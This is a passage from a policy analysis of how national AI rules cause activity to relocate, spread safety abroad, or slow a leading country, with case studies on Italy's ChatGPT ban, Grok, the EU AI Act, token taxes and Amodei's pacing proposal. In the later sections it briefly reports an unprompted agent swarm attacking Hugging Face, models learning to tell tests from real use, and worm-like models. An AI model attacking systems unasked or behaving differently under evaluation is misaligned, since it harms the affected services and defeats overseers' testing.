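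Lancieri and colleagues' main example is Executive Order 14179, with which President Trump rescinded several of his predecessor's AI safety measures in January 2025. They suggested that companies might read it as an invitation to move to the United States. The example is weaker now, because seventeen months later the same administration ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5. Rules can change in the destination country too, so moving for lighter regulation is riskier than a comparison of today's laws suggests.

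Companies can also keep a product out of a strict market without closing their offices there. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. They do not quantify any of these choices, and they mostly treat evasion as something companies do. Users can also evade restrictions, as some did in Italy after OpenAI complied with the country's block on ChatGPT.

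### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for internet addresses in Italy, after the Italian data protection authority found that it violated privacy law. To return to the country, OpenAI added age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and it restored access on 28 April. The ban therefore changed the service even though some Italians got round it.

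Few people expected the ban, which makes it a useful natural experiment. Several research groups used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same period. If outcomes in Italy and France followed parallel trends before the ban, a gap that opened afterwards is probably its effect.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. That figure counted only new software releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and the same programmers' total activity didn't fall. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper, so the 50 percent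 figure can't be relied on as their current result.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a new version of their earlier paper, covers over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compares the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the four after it began and finds no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce any output in the first two working days of the ban, while experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems in their software.

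In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different result from a study of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They tracked these users for eight weeks before the four-week ban, during it and for four weeks afterwards. Italian output was 6.4 percent lower during the ban, and about 15 percent lower among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Overall output returned to normal after the ban.

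The two studies disagree even about whether beginners did better or worse without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect on software projects. But their overall results barely changed when they looked only at the first week of the ban, so study length can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky record only whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues count how much the user did. The ban probably had a modest effect on output, and whether it helped or hurt beginners is uncertain.

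The more useful evidence on leakage is what Italians did to get round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian internet data with a forecast based on data from other EU countries. Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the forecast on a 100-point index on the first working day of the ban, and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9 percent. These numbers don't give a value for λ, because people who search for a VPN may not use one and few people use Tor.

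Bonabi and colleagues think VPNs made little difference to their results, because their estimates for the first week, when they assume few people had a VPN, matched those for the whole ban. That assumption is doubtful, because searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day.

Italians could also have switched to another AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues report that Bard didn't reach the EU until July 2023, nor Claude Europe until May 2024. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, give the same July date for Bard, so Kreitmeir and Raschky are probably wrong about Bard. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, remained available, but Bonabi and colleagues found similar drops in output whether or not Copilot supported a project's programming language, which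 suggests that few Italians switched to it.

Evidence from financial firms suggests that many people did stop using ChatGPT. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked financial analysts' reports with tools that detect AI-written text. Analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. One reason, according to the earlier paper, is that many large firms don't let staff install a VPN on the company network, whereas a self-employed programmer can install one in minutes.

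The same working paper found that shares of Italian firms more exposed to ChatGPT did about 9 percent worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms, after a comparison with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The Italian stock market as a whole didn't change significantly. A 9 percent gap seems far too large to come from losing ChatGPT for four weeks alone. The shares didn't recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have feared future regulation. The share-price result is weaker evidence than the findings on analysts, because the abstract of the 2025 journal version doesn't mention it.

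Together, the Italian studies suggest that λ was above zero but well below 1, so the ban very probably reduced total use. Italians with a VPN reached the same ChatGPT as before, so k was close to 1. A ban on one chatbot today would have a higher λ, because an Italian in 2026 could download a strong open-weight model for free. If that model had weaker safeguards than the banned product, k would be higher too. A four-week ban gives firms no time to relocate, so the Italian case provides almost no evidence about regulatory arbitrage.

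### American limits on stem-cell funding

Research on human embryonic stem cells gives some idea of how a longer restriction affects scientific work. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for this research for the first time, but only for work on 21 existing sets of cells, called lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Scientists worried about the quality of these lines and wanted access to new ones.

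*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) also used a difference-in-differences design to estimate how the policy changed American research, based on publication and citation records. According to the technology think tank ITIF (2012), the study found that American output fell 35 to 40 percent short of the expected level. ITIF overstates the policy by calling it a ban on federal funding. After 2003, the main contributions came from researchers at elite American institutions and from Americans who worked with foreign partners.

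If 100 American papers were expected and only 60 to 65 appeared, the missing ones may have been written in other countries, which would be leakage, or never written at all. The foreign partnerships do show how work can shift without anyone emigrating, since an American scientist could keep her job and let a colleague in another country do what federal money wouldn't pay for.

This is closer to a limit on AI research than to one on deployment. The policy also worked by withholding money. The leading AI developers get most of their money from private investment and sales, so a similar funding rule would barely affect them. But Furman and colleagues conclude that even modest changes in policy can alter who does the research and with whom. AI researchers could probably shift their work faster than biologists did, because they can share code with a foreign partner in seconds and don't have to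 ship living cells.

### Rules tied to the place of use

A government can reduce leakage by applying a rule where people use AI instead of where a company produces it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax that works this way. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and developers usually charge by the number of tokens their model reads and writes. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to every dollar charged for tokens, and the revenue would go to the government of the country where the customer is.

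Suppose a developer has all its servers in country A and sells $100 million of tokens there and $400 million abroad. A 10 percent tax on tokens produced in A would raise $50 million, but the developer could avoid it entirely by moving its servers abroad. The same tax on tokens used in A would raise only $10 million, but the developer would owe it wherever its servers were.

The same trade-off applies to bans on use and bans at the source. A ban on use in A is hard for a company to escape by moving, but in this example it covers only a fifth of the developer's sales. A ban at the source covers all those sales but is much easier to escape.

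Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check how many tokens a developer sells. If the count proved unreliable, the government could charge a standard tax based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors could inspect the model's inner workings. Neither of the first two methods is reliable yet, so the tax would depend on the intrusive inspections that companies are most likely to resist.

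Developers could cheat by under-reporting tokens or by passing off one model as another. Irwin and colleagues consider self-hosted models a core problem, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines never buys tokens. They suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would require many countries to cooperate. They also acknowledge that developers might move to countries with lower taxes, since research on earlier taxes found that innovative firms tend to do so. A tax on use gives them less reason to move, because they would owe the same tax on sales to the same customers wherever they were based.

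Foreign governments might object too. When European countries taxed digital services, mostly provided by American companies, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. Irwin and colleagues therefore recommend that a group of countries adopt the tax together, which would make it harder for the United States to block.

The token tax is meant to raise revenue and soften the economic effects of AI, so it would be a crude safety measure. A request for a pasta recipe might use as many tokens as a request for help with a cyberattack. The proposal also exempts AI that one business sells to another, so a company that replaced its call-centre staff with AI might pay nothing, although *The AI Layoff Trap* identifies that kind of automation as the problem.

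### Duties on cloud providers

Cloud companies could do more than count tokens. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments require them to protect AI systems from theft and attack, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off those who break the rules. For example, a provider could refuse to run an unlicensed model or disable one that had started to spread like a computer worm.

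These duties on cloud providers reduce leakage because they can still apply after a customer moves its work abroad. Heim and colleagues focus on who owns a data centre rather than where it is. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the United States could often still require a provider to keep records on a developer that had moved, or to cut it off. Portugal could impose the same duties on its own cloud companies, but a developer would choose another provider.

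In the example of severe leakage, if 30 percent of the activity moved instead of 60 percent, the net loss of 20 percent would become a net gain of 40 percent. A duty on providers might also lower k if it brought some safeguards to the activity that still moved.

Providers can see only part of what their customers do. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the job used. But the provider would need access to the customer's code and data to confirm that the customer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Checks on computing power would therefore detect an unlicensed training run more easily than harmful use of a licensed model. Some AI developers own their data centres, so they would be monitoring themselves unless the government supervised them directly.

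Duties on cloud providers can also cause leakage. Heim and colleagues warn that unless many countries adopt such duties, AI work may move to places with weaker oversight, and foreign governments may stop buying from American providers that have to report to Washington. How quickly this happened would depend on how much computing power was available elsewhere. The proposal also covers only very large users, partly to protect everyone else's privacy. It doesn't cover people who run a downloaded model on a few chips at home, because they aren't cloud customers.

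## How one country's rules can raise safety abroad

National rules can drive activity abroad, but they can also improve how companies behave there. The EU's 2018 privacy law, the GDPR, protects people in Europe, yet 58 percent of popular websites came to offer Americans the same rights to erase their data and move it elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites this as an example of the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of a large market's rules to other countries.

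The Brussels effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules outside Europe because selling one version of a product is cheaper than selling two. It is de jure when other governments write similar rules into their own law, as Japan, Argentina and New Zealand did after the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung studied the first draft of the AI Act and predicted both forms for parts of it.

### One version or two

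A company that sells AI in many countries can respond to a strict European rule by leaving Europe, selling a compliant version there and another elsewhere, or selling the compliant version everywhere. People outside Europe get a safer product only in the last case.

Suppose a company earns 20 in Europe and 80 elsewhere before compliance costs. Complying with the rule costs a fixed 8 for testing and paperwork. Staff who monitor the system cost another 5 percent of earnings wherever the company sells the compliant version. Maintaining a second, non-compliant version costs either 1 or 10.

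| | Second version costs 1 | Second version costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Europe | 80 | 80 |
| Sells two versions | 90 | 81 |
| Sells the compliant version everywhere | 87 | 87 |

Monitoring outside Europe would cost the company 4, so it applies the rule everywhere if a second version costs more than that. If foreign customers liked the compliant version less, the lost sales would raise this threshold.

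If the fixed cost doubles to 16, a company that can maintain a second version for 1 still earns 82 by staying in Europe. But if a second version costs 10, the company would earn 79 from a single version or 73 from two, both less than it would earn by leaving, so it leaves. The products most likely to follow European rules abroad are therefore also the first that companies will withdraw from Europe if the rules become too expensive.

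The Commission estimated that its draft would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17 percent. Those costs alone probably wouldn't make a large company leave a market worth a fifth of its sales, but they might deter a start-up.

### Bradford's conditions applied to AI

For a country's rules to raise safety abroad, its market has to be large enough that companies don't want to leave it. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more, and cite estimates of about 20 and 22 percent. These figures predate ChatGPT. Europe's small share of the world's AI chips matters less, because a company that leaves the EU market loses customers rather than chips.

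For rules to spread, the companies must also sell in several regions. EU rules on chemicals spread because the chemical industry is global, but EU rules on metals did not spread, because most metal companies are regional. AI developers are more like chemical companies, but the draft's strictest requirements covered only an estimated 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the European market. Some of these systems, such as those for credit scoring and border control, serve mostly national markets.

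Regulators need the capacity to write workable rules and enforce them. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* points to fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. But the Commission's first draft of the Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard no large dataset meets. Enforcement can also fail. Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and blocked action under the GDPR.

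Companies that follow EU standards abroad raise safety there only if those standards are stricter than the local ones in at least some respect. EU standards are clearly stricter than US federal law, but it is less clear whether they are stricter than China's rules. China regulated recommendation algorithms before the EU did, and it requires chatbots to be approved before launch.

Customers must also be unable to avoid the rules easily. Few Europeans will move abroad to get better AI, and the AI Act applies to imported systems. But individuals can get round such rules with a VPN or an open-weight model, and businesses can relocate. A factory that uses AI to manage its workers could move abroad and still sell its goods in Europe, although Siegmann and Anderljung expect the expense to prevent most such moves.

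### Rules on building and rules on use

Bradford's remaining condition is that separate versions are expensive, which depends on how early in production they have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking". If the EU requires more representative training data, a developer that wants a non-compliant version for other markets may have to train two models. But if the EU requires a chatbot to disclose that it's a machine, the developer can show the notice only to users with European internet addresses. Tesla made a similarly late change when it used a software update to reduce the abilities of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, only in Europe.

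Rules on how developers build a model tend to spread to other countries, while rules on its use are easier to confine to one country. Siegmann and Anderljung thought European bans were unlikely to spread through the market, because a ban removes a product from Europe without giving anyone a reason to change it elsewhere.

This distinction is harder to apply to today's most capable models, because developers add many safeguards after training. A developer could run a classifier, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, in one country and switch it off in another. But if a developer has to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe, the results are just as relevant in every other country where it sells that model. If the tests find such abilities, the developer could still ignore the results outside Europe, but it would then be knowingly selling a dangerous model.

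### The AI Act outside Europe

The final AI Act sets duties, missing from the first draft, for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. They took effect in August 2025. According to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, document the results so that regulators can check them, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

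American companies supply most of the models and systems that Europeans use, so the EU AI Act could affect these companies a great deal. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that compliance costs could deter American investment and weaken the United States' lead over China. This prediction about costs does not show whether the companies would behave differently outside Europe.

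Public evidence of changed behaviour is thin. The Brussels Times cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation sample of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reports that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. That is a much stronger claim, because a company based in California must still follow the Act if it sells AI in Europe. A company might also mention the Act only to warn investors about possible fines. The 58 percent figure for the GDPR is better evidence because it measures what websites offered to Americans.

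In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. The AI Act may have encouraged some of them to do so, but they could have had other reasons.

Other evidence suggests the Brussels effect may be weaker for AI than for privacy. The Brussels Times notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services. IBTimes UK's *3 Years After ChatGPT, the World Still Can't Agree on AI Rules* (2026) reports that academics and policymakers consider the European, American and Chinese regimes "structurally incompatible", which would prevent a company from using one compliance programme everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung assumed, for simplicity, that a product meeting EU rules would meet every other country's. Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for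 AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national power.

Europeans have also waited longer for some AI products, including Bard, Claude and models from Meta and Apple. These delays began before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect, so those duties didn't directly cause them. The companies may have anticipated the Act, but European privacy and competition law could also explain the delays. Meta and Apple cited legal uncertainty, which could refer to any of these laws.

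### The 2026 postponement

In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed parts of the AI Act through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. It moved the high-risk requirements, the first of which had been due in August 2026, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). IBTimes UK reports that it also gave companies with generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content their systems produce.

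The postponement may be evidence of competitive pressure. The US government had dropped many of its AI safety rules and was treating regulation as a threat to American technological leadership. European lawmakers had reason to fear that strict rules would put their companies further behind.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave a more practical reason. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready, and some member states hadn't yet appointed the authorities to supervise them. But it also presented the wider package as a way to reduce paperwork and help European companies compete, so both explanations may be right.

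The Omnibus postponed the EU's high-risk requirements but not its duties on general-purpose models, even though those duties fall on the companies facing the fiercest international competition. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI-made intimate images created without consent. If the standards appear and the EU then postpones the high-risk requirements again, competitive pressure will become the more convincing explanation for the delays. Until those requirements take effect, foreign companies have less reason to design their products around them, and foreign governments can't see how well the requirements work.

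### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

A much narrower national measure also produced results. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network X. In late December 2025, many X users asked it to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear. The research group AI Forensics studied posts from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

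Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, and the Philippines followed. On 14 January, X announced new restrictions in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X would also stop users from generating new images of this kind, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Only paying subscribers could now create or edit images through the account, according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

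News reports disagreed about where the restrictions applied. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the editing block as worldwide and the image-generation block as local. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it’s illegal* presents the restrictions as a response to local law. X's statement supports the first account, because it set no geographical limit on the editing block.

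The restrictions didn't fully work. A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images. Ofcom, the British media regulator, later confirmed that X had taken measures to stop Grok's account from creating intimate images, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). But Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-made content still on Grok.

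Indonesia announced on 1 February that it was restoring access to Grok after X promised in writing to improve the service and prevent misuse. Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that Malaysia restored access after similar promises. It also reports that xAI offered to adapt Grok to the Philippine market and exclude all pornographic content there. According to Mint's *Grok deepfake controversy*, the Indonesian communications ministry intended to keep testing X's measures.

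The blocks probably explain these local promises, but they explain the worldwide restriction on editing less well. Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It could fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). India, France, Canada and the EU had also called for action, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and California announced an investigation on the same day as X's statement. Nobody can separate the effects of so many governments acting within ten days, but the larger ones could threaten X with heavier losses. The smaller countries may have contributed by acting faster, since they cut off access while Ofcom was still gathering evidence.

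British law protects only people in Britain, so it didn't require a worldwide restriction. X may have chosen one because a picture edited in one country can appear in every other. The company kept other changes local. In October 2026, it stopped people in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content in the separate Grok app, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). The theory of early forking predicts this, since a developer can easily switch off a feature by location.

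The legal outcome was still open in late 2026. Ofcom said in October that it would now decide whether X had complied with British law. The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two American state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing and launching the chatbot.

### Shared evidence

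National rules can also produce knowledge that other countries use. If the EU makes a developer test a model for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, Kenya can use them without paying for its own tests. Such results resemble a best-shot good.

Christoph wants tests, documentation and incident reports to follow common formats, so that a regulator in one country can interpret findings from an evaluator in another. Incident reports would then show what earlier tests missed. He expects countries that import AI to benefit most, because those that hope to build it themselves may prefer to develop their own tests, even at higher cost.

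Safety evidence gathered under one country's rules helps other countries only if they can see it. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, but a confidential report in Brussels doesn't help a regulator in Nairobi. The AI Forensics study of Grok was more useful abroad because anyone could read it. Shared tests can also spread false reassurance. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so every country that relied on the same test could miss the same danger.

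### Proof that a rule works

A government that acts first also shows others what happens when it enforces a rule. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which acting early can entrench ineffective rules but waiting can leave people exposed. Another country's experience makes that choice easier. For example, OpenAI's quick return to Italy showed other governments that the company could meet a regulator's demands. Indonesia's experience with Grok similarly showed that regulators can obtain written commitments, but it also gave governments a reason to check whether companies keep them.

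Siegmann and Anderljung thought the countries most likely to copy the AI Act were smaller ones that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to oppose it. Companies that already comply with the Act may encourage their own governments to copy it, because local competitors would then face similar costs. But similar laws don't prove that one government copied the other, since both may have responded independently to the same problem.

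A copied law may also fail to protect anyone. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, although it had led to little significant litigation in Europe. A government that copied the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems now would be adopting rules that nobody has yet enforced.

### When the gains outweigh relocation

The earlier leakage formula can include these foreign gains. If a rule removes 1 unit of risk at home and relocation adds λk units abroad, the net safety gain is 1 − λk. If companies or governments that adopt the rule or use its evidence also remove g units abroad, the net gain rises to 1 − λk + g.

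In the example of severe leakage, λk was 1.2, so the rule reduces total risk only if g is above 0.2. Suppose existing foreign activity carries 4 units of risk, and companies responsible for a quarter of that risk start to apply the rule everywhere. If the rule removes 30 percent of the risk in their activity, g is 4 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.3. Total risk then falls by 0.1 instead of rising by 0.2.

But that example concerned a ban on AI agents, and a ban gives companies little reason to change what they do in other countries. Its g would probably be close to zero unless other governments copied it. A testing requirement is more likely to raise safety abroad, because it gives companies less reason to move and its results are relevant wherever they sell the same model.

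The size of the market matters as well. A company that earned only 1 in Portugal wouldn't spend 8 to comply with a Portuguese rule, however expensive a second version was. It would leave, and people abroad would gain nothing. Indonesia could win concessions from X partly because restricting an image feature is cheap. Even a country with a very large market can ask for too much. Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

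## How long a leading country can slow down alone

A country whose developers are ahead in AI can slow them down for some time before anyone catches up. How long depends on its lead time, the number of months a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability. In the pause model, a larger lead made it easier to hold back alone, but each country chose only once, so the lead never ran out.

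### How quickly a lead runs out

Suppose two countries normally make one month of progress per month, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader then slows by a fraction f. The follower gets a share θ of its progress from the leader, for example by studying the leader's models, and that share slows down too. The leader now moves at a speed of 1 − f and the follower at 1 − θf, so each month the lead shrinks by

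f(1 − θ) months.

Suppose a leader is four months ahead and drops to half speed. If θ is 0, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the follower catches up after 8 months. If θ is 0.5, the lead lasts 16 months. The table gives the number of months until the follower catches up.

| Lead at the start | Half speed, θ = 0 | Half speed, θ = 0.5 | Full stop, θ = 0 | Full stop, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
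| 4 months | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 months | 14 | 28 | 7 | 14 |
| 12 months | 24 | 48 | 12 | 24 |

A leading country can delay its progress by a total of L/(1 − θ) before it loses its lead, where L is the lead at the start. With a seven-month lead and θ at 0.5, that is 14 months. The total is the same for a full stop as for half speed, because a full stop uses up the lead twice as fast but also delays progress twice as much each month. A government would probably want to keep some of its lead, and if it kept three months, the total delay would fall to 8 months.

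The formula assumes the follower doesn't react. But the follower could spend more on AI once it sees a chance to overtake. It might also reach the point where AI speeds up AI research while the leader is still holding back, and would then close the rest of the gap much faster than the table shows.

### The size of the American lead

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add two months to the American lead. Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*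 (2026).

Other measures make the race look much closer. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of just 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. This is consistent with a lead of seven months, because a few points on a test can take months to gain. But estimating how long the leader can wait requires a figure in months.

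An average lead also hides differences between abilities. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the US in agentic coding, where an AI system writes and tests software on its own. A short lead may be worst there, because the same skill helps with cyberattacks and with building the next model.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a poor measure of the gap between China and the United States, though people often use it as one because the best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones mostly closed. Developers in either country can choose to publish their weights or keep them private. If China's draft export controls take effect, its developers may stop releasing the weights of their strongest models. The gap between open and closed models would then widen even if Chinese developers hadn't fallen behind. Other countries also publish open models, some of them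 built on Chinese ones. In June 2026, for example, the city government of Rio de Janeiro released a model based on Alibaba's Qwen.

None of these figures measures deployment. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before the events of 2026, divides the race into computing power, models and applications. It puts America ahead in the first two and predicts that China will do best in the third, since China already builds factories and infrastructure faster. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites data from the measurement company Larridin indicating that Chinese models could handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. A country could be seven months behind at the frontier and still get more out of AI in its factories than the leader does. An American delay at the frontier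 might change very little for such a country.

### How much the follower depends on the leader

ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" for following closely behind the leader, as a cyclist rides in another's slipstream to save effort. One form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Followers can also copy techniques the leader has shown to work, buy training data that has become cheaper, or steal secrets.

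The best available estimate of how much distillation helps China catch up comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

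θ is not necessarily 0.5, because half of the lead isn't the same as half of the follower's progress. If distillation always closes half of the gap that would otherwise exist, θ is 0.5, and a slowdown in America slows China too. The leader could then delay for 13 months before losing its lead. If distillation is instead worth a fixed 6.5 months, however fast the leader moves, θ is 0 and the leader could delay for only 6.5 months. Which assumption is closer to the truth may well change over time, because a follower can go on learning from old models for a while after new ones stop appearing.

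To stop distillation, American developers now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest answers. Anthropic claims that early evidence points to a drop of 90 to 99 percent in the data harvested, though it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk says a coding model's actions remain visible to the customer even when its reasoning is hidden.

If these measures blocked distillation completely, the American lead might grow towards 13 months, but θ would also fall to 0. If distillation had been halving the gap, the leader could delay for up to 13 months with or without it. Blocking distillation would then keep the leader further ahead in the meantime without giving it more time in total. It would give the leader more time only if distillation reduces the gap by something closer to a fixed number of months than a fixed proportion.

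The loss also depends on the kind of restraint. American developers' 13-month lead without distillation corresponds to a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same number of months, each is worth a little over three. Giving up half their computing power would therefore reduce the lead to just under 10 months, where it would stay as long as the new ratio held. The table shows a much larger loss for two years at half speed. The 16-fold figure is uncertain, however. Epoch's shares for the two countries as a whole, 72 and 10 percent, suggest a ratio of about 7 to 1.

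Delaying release may reduce the lead even less. If American developers finish their models on schedule but hold each one back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese developers must wait six months longer to copy it. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. The delay still costs American developers revenue and doesn't prevent theft. But its effect on the gap gives a government a strong reason to limit release before limiting development.

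### Amodei's proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

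He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Developers could now learn a great deal from studying their models, and he thought an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, each leading developer would first give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on pace, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

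Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, though he argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. A substantial limit on the overall pace of development would be the hardest.

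Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies alone slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". This warning matches the formula only when θ is 0. It is also hard to reconcile with the extra year or two he hoped for. With a seven-month lead, the United States could delay by a year without falling behind only if θ were at least 0.42, and by two years only if it were above 0.7. Amodei's plan therefore depends on a larger lead or on China's agreement.

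### Support and refusals

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already called on the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. Industry leaders later joined them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support.

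President Trump rejected a slowdown the next day, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they built, but he too stressed staying ahead of China.

Amodei proposed a slower pace, not the moratorium Johnson argued against. Johnson and Bessent are right that slowing down would probably use up some of America's lead. Their real disagreement with Amodei is over how much of that lead America could spare, and neither of them said how much.

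Other critics distrusted the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he didn't want the industry to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few powerful companies from one country writing the rules under an exemption from competition law. His objection matters for the second step, because it would be hard to persuade even friendly governments to accept a slowdown that only American companies had designed.

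On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Amodei welcomed it as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. None of these measures slows development, so the accord neither reduces the American lead nor addresses the concern about pace that started the argument.

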